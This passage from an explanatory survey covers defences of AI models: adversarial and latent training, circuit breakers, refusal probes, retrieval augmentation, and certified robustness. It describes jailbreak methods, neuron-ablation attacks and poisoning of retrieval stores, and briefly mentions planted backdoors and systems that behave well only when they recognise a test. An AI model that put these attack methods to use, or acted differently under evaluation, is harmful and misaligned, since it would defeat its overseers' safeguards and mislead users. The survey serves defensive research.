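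The retraining took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The table shows LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests under white-box attacks on the images.

| Image encoder | Budget in training | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

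These scores average the share of correct answers with caption scores that can exceed 100, so they are not percentages. An older method that trained the encoder on labelled pictures reduced clean performance more. With a training budget of 2/255, it lowered the clean average to 61.6.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder from scratch to resist attacks, using a web-scale collection of captioned pictures altered to make the encoder match them to the wrong captions. They then trained the whole of LLaVA on pictures altered to make it predict the wrong next word, which produced Delta2-LLaVA. The second stage worked only with the robust encoder, and it ruined the model when they used ordinary CLIP.

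*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study of run-time reasoning, compares three versions of LLaVA under white-box attack at 4/255. The ordinary version scores 1.0 on average, FARE 20.1 and Delta2-LLaVA 61.5. On one question-answering test, the three score 0.0%, 23.0% and 61.0%. The ordinary model scores 74.5% on the same test without an attack, so Delta2-LLaVA's heavy adversarial training preserved most of the ability to answer questions when the pictures are attacked.

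The gap between 20.1 and 61.5 has several causes. This FARE encoder was trained with a budget of 2/255, half of what the attackers could use, while Delta2-LLaVA's was trained with 8/255. Delta2-LLaVA's encoder is also larger and learned from different data. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it scored 74.8% on clean pictures and 60.0% at 4/255, compared with 76.6% and 0% for the original CLIP. It did much worse than CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen to be difficult, scoring 46.1% against 77.5%. An ordinary encoder trained on another data set scored only 46.5% there, so the loss may come from the data rather than from adversarial training.

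Attacks that do succeed against Delta2-LLaVA look different from those that work on the ordinary model. McDonald and colleagues' attack had to make a football visibly boxier to get Delta2-LLaVA to describe it as a cube, whereas noise that left the ball's shape intact was enough to fool the ordinary model.

### Attacking activations during training

Attackers cannot change words by tiny amounts, but they can do so with activations. *Latent adversarial training* uses this to bring gradient search to language models. Let $f$ be the layers up to some point in the network and $g$ the rest, so that the model's output is $g(f(x))$. Ordinary adversarial training alters $x$. The latent version alters the activations:

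$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The search over activations reaches some states that no input could produce. Casper and colleagues don't expect real attackers to edit activations. They accept these states because they want to cover failures that developers have no examples of, and a wider search may include those failures.

The researchers tested an ImageNet classifier on 18 kinds of image attack not used in its training. They trained many versions and measured the area under the curve of the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Latent training enlarged this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but for a classifier of violent text the advantage was only 1.1%. Most versions of the image classifier became more vulnerable to the 18 attacks after ordinary adversarial training. In some language-model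 experiments, both methods strengthened a *trojan*, a hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted through the training data.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ and a refusal $y$. The method searches for the change in activations that makes $\tilde{y}$ most likely, then trains the model to give $y$ despite that change. It alters activations at four layers and, in the version below, also alters the vectors that represent the prompt's words. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model.

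| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| White-box search for text to add to the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Second language model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The middle column shows that much of the gain on the first two attacks came from ordinary refusal training. Compared with refusal training alone, latent training roughly halved the success rate of the first attack and cut the other two rates by about three quarters. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The success rates may be too high, because an automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, but Sheshadri and colleagues did find working jailbreaks by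 hand.

### Circuit breakers

Latent training teaches the model to refuse even when its internal state has been disturbed. A *circuit breaker* instead changes the internal state that would lead the model to write a harmful answer, so that the model can no longer continue the answer. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of text: harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and ordinary conversations with proper refusals included.

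Let $h$ and $h'$ be the old and new representations of a harmful text, and $b$ and $b'$ those of a benign one. The loss is

$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\, \cos(h, h')\big) + c_r \,\|b - b'\|_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. So the first term turns harmful states away from their old direction, and the second holds benign states in place. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls from a chosen value $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while $c_r$ rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$.

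Suppose a representation has only two numbers and $\alpha$ is 1. The original model is in state (1, 2) when it writes a harmful answer and in state (3, 0) when it writes a recipe. Before training, the new model has the same states, so the cosine between the old and new harmful states is 1 and the loss is 1. Suppose the new model then learns to add a correction to every state, equal to the state's second number times (0.5, −1.5). The correction to the harmful state is (1, −3), which moves it to (2, −1). The cosine is now zero, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The recipe state stays at (3, 0) because its second number is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Half the correction would have moved the harmful state to (1.5, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.71. Reversing the harmful state to (−1, −2) would not reduce the loss further, since the loss counts negative cosines as zero.

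The method relies on harmful and benign states being separable. Suppose a nurse's question about overdoses also puts the model in state (1, 2). Any correction then moves both states. At the end of training, both weights are 0.5. Moving the two states to (2, −1) gives a loss of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, because the benign state has moved by √10. Leaving them in place gives a loss of only 0.5, so training would leave the harmful state unchanged. In a real model, such overlap could let some harmful answers through or make the model refuse some harmless requests.

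Zou and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model. They compared the result with a Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained against a white-box attack that searches for text to add to the prompt. The averages below cover plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack.

| Share of harmful requests answered | Original | Adversarially trained | Circuit breakers |
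|---|---|---|---|
| White-box search for added text | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Second language model rewords the request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average over all ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

The adversarially trained model did best against the attack used in its training but poorly against the other two. Circuit breakers did well against all three without training on any of them, as expected from the argument about shared internal states. On Llama-3-8B, they lowered the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. Mistral's conversation quality score fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

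The protection carried over to new attacks better than to new kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category, such as cybercrime, the model resisted requests in other categories less well, depending on how similar they were to the training category. The method also works only when the output itself is harmful. It cannot stop an attack that makes an image classifier answer "dog" for a cat, because "dog" is a harmless word. The same limit probably applies to many prompt injections, because an agent may be in much the same internal state whether it forwards an invoice to an attacker or for its user. All these tests used single exchanges rather than long conversations, and attackers who adapted to the defence later broke it.

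### Reading the states without changing them

Moving harmful states always risks moving benign ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. At regular intervals while the model writes, the system briefly inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The probe scores the activations at that marker, and the system stops the answer if the score is too high.

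With this method, harmful and harmless conversations had overlapping representations right after the user's prompt, but the overlap shrank as the answer grew longer. Over samples from throughout the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words), probes at the marker distinguished the two with more than 99.5% accuracy. Activations at the model's own latest word separated them less well. The states are therefore separable at some places in the network and some points in the answer, and the model may write some harmful text before the probe can detect it.

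In one test, the attacker supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Without the probe, Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on any of four test sets. With the probe, the system stopped at least 99.7% of cases. The probe also cut the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack from over 50% to 2%. It raised a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. These were in addition to the 14.0% of such requests that Gemma already refused without the probe.

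None of the attacks in the main experiments were designed to fool the probe. The probe also protects a model only when its operator runs it, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the probe.

### Other routes to the same harm

Redirecting one set of harmful internal states helps only if the model has no other internal route to the same answer. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested this on Llama-3-8B with attackers who can edit the model and switch off the neurons that matter most for refusal. On a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a fully useful harmful answer), one such attack scored 0.84 on the undefended model and 0.79 on a model with circuit breakers. Yet the same circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of ten black-box attacks from 48.3% to 16.1%.

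Their explanation is that refusal in current models depends on a small share of the neurons. To spread it out, they find the neurons on which refusal depends most, switch them off a few at a time, and keep training the model to prefer refusals, so that other parts of the network have to take over. They then switch the original neurons back on. The attack that had scored 0.79 against circuit breakers scored 0.03 against this model. The training had included no examples of the black-box attacks, which succeeded 17.8% of the time, slightly more often than with circuit breakers.

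The side effects on Llama-3-8B were mixed. Scores fell by 0.4 points on MMLU and 3.7 on a set of school science questions, but rose by 14.3 on a test of truthfulness. Wrongful refusals fell from 5% to 1%, but that test had only 100 prompts, and the model had trained on 150 others from the same collection. Smaller models sometimes gained less. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ten black-box attacks still succeeded 33.0% of the time, down from 53.1%.

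Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then ran a second neuron-removal attack, the one they had used to choose neurons for training, for three times the usual number of rounds. Its score on the defended Llama-3-8B rose from 0.11 to 0.25, compared with 0.81 on the undefended model after the usual number of rounds. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's hosted model cannot remove neurons, so these attacks matter mainly for models whose parameters are public.

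## The case for better models: retrieving evidence at run time

Adversarial training and circuit breakers change a model's parameters. *Retrieval augmentation* instead fetches documents at run time and has the model answer from them. Suppose a technician asks an assistant how often to inspect the brake of a goods lift. A model that answers from memory must have learned the right interval in training without confusing it with the intervals for many similar machines, and the manufacturer may have changed it since. With retrieval, the model only has to read the interval from the current manual.

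### How retrieval augmentation works

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into passages, often a paragraph long. Splitting at a fixed length can divide a concept between passages or add irrelevant text, as Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*. A second model, the *retriever*, turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers like a model's internal representations. Passages on similar subjects have embeddings that point in similar directions.

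When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it too and ranks the passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's. If the technician's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a passage on brake inspection at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, and a passage on the lift's paintwork at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0. The system keeps the top five or ten passages. Many systems also use a *reranker*, a slower model that reads each passage together with the question and reorders the list. The system then places the chosen passages in the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite the ones used.

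The method got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their model did not put all the passages into one prompt. It computed how likely an answer was given each passage separately, and averaged:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} w(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $z$ one of the top passages. The weight $w(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the retriever assigns to the passage, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$ after reading $x$ and $z$. (A variant takes the average afresh for each word, so that different words can draw on different passages.)

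Suppose three passages have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model would answer "every six months" with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after reading each. The weighted average is 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.79. If someone rewrites the third passage and its weight stays the same, the average changes by less than 0.1, whatever the new text contains. Most later systems put all the passages into one prompt so that the model can combine them, but this removes the limit and allows one passage to change the whole answer.

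### Why retrieval should make a model safer

In *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025) name three weaknesses that retrieval is meant to address: outdated training data, invented content and a lack of transparency. A hospital that changes a dosing rule can replace one document the same afternoon, without retraining the model. A doctor who doubts an answer can open the cited passage. If the answer was wrong, the hospital can look for the passage responsible and correct it, whereas an error stored across a model's billions of parameters can't be fixed by editing a passage.

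Retrieval can also help a model generalise. A model may have seen a rare disease too few times in training to learn about it reliably, but a retriever needs only one good article on it. The model can then treat an unfamiliar question as a reading task, which it has had a lot of practice at. This works only if the document store contains the article and the retriever finds it.

### Evidence from medicine

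*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies, measures how often a system's first suggestion was the right disease. Language models on their own were right in 35.4% of cases, and augmented systems in 52.5%. The accuracy of models on their own also tended to fall by about 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the test set's share of extremely rare diseases. This fits the idea that models retain the least information about the rarest diseases.

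The 17-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, though, because the augmented group also includes agents and models with extra training, and the two groups were mostly not compared on the same cases. Results varied so much between studies that chance could explain almost none of the variation, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

Models can still get many questions wrong when they have access to the relevant guideline. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on an established set of questions about dental patients' risk of heart infection. Each model had access to the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline and answered the set five times. With no further prompting, the best model averaged 83.6%, getting about one question in six wrong. Both results come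 from test cases and do not show what happens to patients.

Such errors can arise because the retriever missed the right passage or because the model misread it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the two by choosing which documents the models received. They put 1,000 harmless general questions to five small open-weight models, which answered 4% to 10% correctly from memory. With a document containing the answer, the models got 82% to 92% right. With a mixture of distracting documents and limited relevant evidence, they got 20% to 33%. Retrieval can therefore improve accuracy greatly, but much of the gain disappears when the retriever returns poor material.

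### More accurate answers and safer conduct

All these figures measure whether answers are correct. But a model also has to decline some requests, and answering those correctly is a failure. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran the same five models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The table shows the share each model answered correctly.

| Model | Harmless, from memory | Harmless, answer in a document | Harmful, from memory | Harmful, answer in a document |
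|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% |

Retrieval helped every model with both kinds of question. However, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that keeping harmful material out of the document store is not enough to make a retrieval system safe.

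In one study, eleven models received 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword-based retriever ranked highest. The share of unsafe answers rose markedly for most models. For Llama-3-8B, which had been among the most cautious, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. That model gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

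Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful document. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer in 31.5% of those cases and in 7.9% of the rest, so its overall rate was

$$0.053 \times 31.5\% + 0.947 \times 7.9\% \approx 9.2\%.$$

The second term is much larger, so about four in five unsafe answers came after the model had read only harmless documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, given a text on why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, a model wrote a misleading speech in favour of denial. At other times the model added material from its own memory, although it was instructed to use only the documents. This also weakens the case for citations, since part of an answer may not come from the cited text. An and colleagues suspect that safety training is the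 cause. Developers mostly teach models to refuse using questions that come without documents, and a request to summarise sources may look different enough that models don't apply what they learned. If so, refusal has failed to generalise, and developers might fix this by including documents in safety training.

The effect varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when the documents were harmless. Gemma-7B seemed to become safer, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions when given documents, so part of the apparent improvement came from its inability to use them.

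Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the explanation more directly by adding two conditions. One used documents on the question's topic that did not contain the answer, and the other used random documents on subjects such as gardening. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers with random documents, so a longer prompt is not enough to undo safety training. On-topic documents clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only in Qwen. The rate rose slightly in Phi-4, and the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents.

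Both studies found that retrieval can make a model less safe, but harmless documents appear to contribute less to the problem in the later one. One possible reason is that An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained useful parts of an answer. The studies also tested different models, and neither included the frontier models of 2026.

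Some of the apparent safety in these tests will not last either. Models given random documents often declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous. Without documents, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds to answer one question about causing fatal car accidents, but with gardening texts in its prompt it replied only that they did not cover the subject. Such a refusal gives no reason to expect that the model would still refuse if a document did contain the information.

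### Anyone who can write to the store can influence the answer

Adding a document store gives attackers a new way to manipulate the model's output. They no longer need access to the model or the user's prompt if they can put text into a source that the retriever searches, such as a public encyclopedia, a web page or a company's shared drive.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) made this risk widely known. The attacker chose questions and a false answer to each, and could add five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 texts. In the black-box version, the attacker could not read the store or query the language model or the retriever. The system still gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

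Later tests found lower and much more variable success rates. The model behind the 97% figure is no longer available. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same attack succeeded on 62% of questions with GPT-4o-mini. Adding a moderate number of further correct texts to the store reduced this to 11%, and adding a large number reduced it to 3%, because the correct texts took most of the top places in the retrieval ranking.

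A newer attack, CorruptRAG, held up better in the same tests, with 88%, 50% and 20%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced the attack, in which the attacker may add only one text per question. Redundancy therefore gives a system some protection, but a store has the least redundancy on rare subjects. Retrieval should help most on those subjects, but they are probably also the easiest to poison.

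The early tests left out other features of real systems, such as splitting documents into short passages and reranking them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these steps make older attacks much less effective, but that an attack designed with them in mind recovered most of the lost effectiveness.

The choice of language model also makes a large difference. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack succeeded in 7 of 15 trials against GPT-5.3 and in 14 of 15 against Llama 4. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 it succeeded in 9 of 15, but only one of those successes led to a safety violation. Fifteen trials are too few to rank models with similar scores. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared single-document attacks on eight models and found that no attack was the most effective against all of them, so a system that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

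### Answering from each passage separately

When a system puts every passage into one prompt, a single malicious passage can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) returns to treating passages separately. Its method, RobustRAG, has the model answer once from each passage (or small group of passages) and then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one of them.

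For a multiple-choice question, the system can simply take a vote. Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for answer A, two for B and one for C. An attacker who rewrites a passage can at most take one vote from A and give it to B. After two rewritten passages A leads by 5 to 4 and still wins. After three, B leads by 5 to 4. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the leader survives any $m$ corrupted passages as long as

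$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m.$$

This is a certificate, and it holds whatever the malicious passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system.

An attacker who can add passages but not rewrite existing ones has less power, because each new passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, regardless of its vote. If the three lowest-ranked passages in the example had voted for B, B and C, replacing them with three malicious passages would still leave A ahead 7 to 3. Xiang and colleagues use this weaker attacker for their main results.

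Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

Suppose the system keeps words that appear in at least three of ten answers, and one passage is malicious. In the other nine answers, "Everest" appears six times, "Nepal" and "Himalayas" twice each, and "Tibet" once. The system will keep "Everest" whatever the attacker does. The attacker can raise the count for "Tibet" only to two, and for a new word such as "Fuji" only to one, so the system will drop both. The attacker can control only whether the system keeps "Nepal" and "Himalayas", which leaves four possible sets of keywords. If the model answers correctly from all four,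 no malicious passage can make it answer wrongly.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages from Google Search for each. Without an attack, Mistral-7B got 71% right with keyword counting and 69% with ordinary retrieval. They could certify a correct answer against one malicious passage for 38% of the questions, and for 71% when the questions were multiple-choice.

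Under an actual poisoning attack, the free-text version got 72% right, while ordinary retrieval dropped to 16%. The accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between 38% and 72%. Across the tests, the method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

Independent tests have been less favourable. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 62% to 31%. The attack supplied nearly all of the five retrieved passages, so the certificate did not apply. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) adapted the keyword method and used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. With one poisoned passage, the defence cut the endorsement rate on Natural Questions from 42% to 20%. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, so a method that reads passages separately is poorly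 suited to them. The endorsement rate there was 35% without the defence and 38% with it (leaving out a fifth of the questions, mostly unclear cases).

Dahal and Xiong also showed that the scoring method can decide which defence looks best. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between sources, reduced the number of answers that the judge scored as endorsing the attacker's claim from 35 in 100 to 11. This improvement disappeared when they counted every answer that mentioned the claim, because many of the defended answers mentioned it in order to question it. That count was 60 in 100 with or without TrustRAG. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements to 61.

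The certificate holds only if the number of malicious passages retrieved stays within an assumed limit. Those passages can appear at any rank, but the method cannot limit how many there are. An attacker who controls the ranking can fill all ten places, leaving no honest votes. Even without such an attacker, the method needs more useful passages than malicious ones. If only one article in the store covers a rare disease, a single false article is enough to remove that majority.

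Later defences are designed to make the assumption safer. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the defence into the retrieval step, so that fewer malicious passages reach the model. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen and Imana, 2025) gives more weight to highly ranked pages, because search companies have spent decades making their rankings hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues had declined to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Whether rank can be trusted depends on the store, since getting a page to the top of a major search engine takes a good deal of effort, while a file on a company's shared drive may need only a suitable title to rank highly.

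## The case for guarantees: certification and proof

The voting certificate for retrieval holds against any text an attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than an assumed number of passages. Some researchers want guarantees of this kind wherever an AI system's failure would be serious, because a lower failure rate protects least against someone who is searching for the remaining failures.

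Suppose a bank's assistant mishandles one message in ten million. If customers send 10,000 ordinary messages a day, the bank can expect a failure about every three years. An attacker who finds one of the bad messages can send it repeatedly. Better training might make bad messages ten times rarer, so that ordinary customers send one about every 27 years, but the attacker still needs to find only one. A proof that the assistant correctly handles every message in a set rules out this attack for messages in that set.

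Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can establish only so much. They give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. They add that someone could plant a backdoor that testers have practically no chance of finding without its trigger, and that a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during it.

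They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory more than having a proof, since bridge engineers also rely on tested materials and generous safety margins.

### Proof as a limit on what a machine can do

Even a system intelligent enough to outwit its testers cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their approach in *Provably safe systems* on this fact. A short, simple program can check a proof even if finding it took great intelligence, so people could accept a proof from a system they do not trust.

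Their main building block is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a stated specification. Chips would not run any program without such a proof, and secure hardware would check physical actions in the same way. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to make and release a virus. Neither the DNA-synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past several independent checks.

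Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A network would first learn how to do a task. People, with help from AI, would then write a specification, and AI would write an ordinary program that does the task, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. This approach replaces the model instead of improving it. It also depends on turning a network's skill into readable code, which is much easier for scheduling trains than for holding a conversation.

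They consider some specifications easy to write, for instance that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who talks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the computer would still meet its specification when the thief logged in.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, it would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, meals and exercise. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to stay below one in a million. The *verifier* produces a proof that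 the controller meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

Without a world model, a verifier can prove claims only about outputs, such as that no dose exceeds two units, but whether two units are dangerous depends on the patient. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to be conservative where feasible.

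The guarantee can be weaker than a proof for all inputs. It may be a proved upper limit on the chance of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as the verifier gets more computing time. Developers can make the AI system by any method, and nobody needs to understand its internals, as long as the verifier can check the system or its outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no world model, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, level 3 is causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is models formally derived from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the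 people around it.

### Carrying ranges through a network

Verifying a neural network means finding out what it can output for every input in a set. *Interval bound propagation* replaces each input value with the range of values that an attacker could choose, then works out the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$$

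The network labels a picture "cat" if the score $s$ is above zero. For a picture with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the neurons output 0.8 and 0, and the score is 0.5. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can set $x_1$ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

The first neuron's output ranges from 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, when $x_1$ is lowest and $x_2$ is highest, to 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. For the second neuron, $x_1 - 2x_2$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.1, so the output ranges from 0 to 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1, so no attack within the budget can change the answer.

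The lowest score that an attacker can reach is 0.2, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$. The calculated bound is lower because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which would need $x_1$ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. This gap can prevent the method from certifying a picture that is safe. If the constant in the score were −0.45 instead of −0.3, for example, the true minimum would be 0.05 but the bound would be −0.05.

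A verifier can recover that certificate by splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.6. In the lower half, $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and $h_2$ is 0, so the score is at least 0.05. In the upper half, $h_1$ is at least 0.7 and $h_2$ is at most 0.1, so the score is at least 0.15. The score is therefore positive over the whole range. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce a billion.

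In a deep network the slack tends to grow with each layer. Developers therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow, by computing the loss from the worst score that the ranges allow. This interval training can overestimate the worst-case loss but never underestimate it, as adversarial training can. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a critique of certification research, that a related method called convex relaxation usually gives tighter bounds. Both methods need more time and memory as the model grows, and both restrict how developers can design it.

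### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* works with almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most common prediction. The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. An attacker makes a change $\delta$ of length $r$, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. This shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The guarantee has to hold for the worst classifier that fits the observed $p$, which is the one whose share of "cat" answers falls most under this shift.

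Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that that worst classifier fails on exactly the copies far along the direction of $\delta$, because those become more common after the move. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$, so only the noise along that direction matters.

Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $t$. If the boundary is at distance $a$ from the original picture, the share of copies on the "cat" side is $\Phi(a/\sigma)$. This must equal $p$, so $a = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $r$, and the share becomes

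$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a - r}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, about 1.16. For any classifier, an attack of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the copies classified as "cat". The system can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

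The usual test on CIFAR-10 limits how far each value may move, not the total length of the change. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, the change has length 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This exceeds the certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate does not cover all of a standard threat model. By Cullen and colleagues' conversion rule, a radius of 1.16 covers every attack that moves each value by up to 1.16/√3,072, or a little over 5/255.

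Extending the radius to 1.74 at this noise level would require $p$ to be about 0.99975. Even if the classifier answered "cat" for all of 10,000 noisy copies, the cautious estimate of $p$ at 99.9% confidence would be 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60. Ten times as many copies could be enough if the classifier answered "cat" for all of them. Doubling the noise would lower the required $p$ to about 0.96, but the classifier would then have to recognise cats under noise with a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to full colour.

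### How far certificates reach

Proved accuracy is well below the accuracy that survives known attacks. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) certified correct answers for 40.06% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at 8/255. Unusually, each neuron in their network measures a distance, so the network's output can never change by more than the largest change to its inputs. The network was right on about 54% of unaltered pictures. The best network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, but the robust accuracy is not proved.

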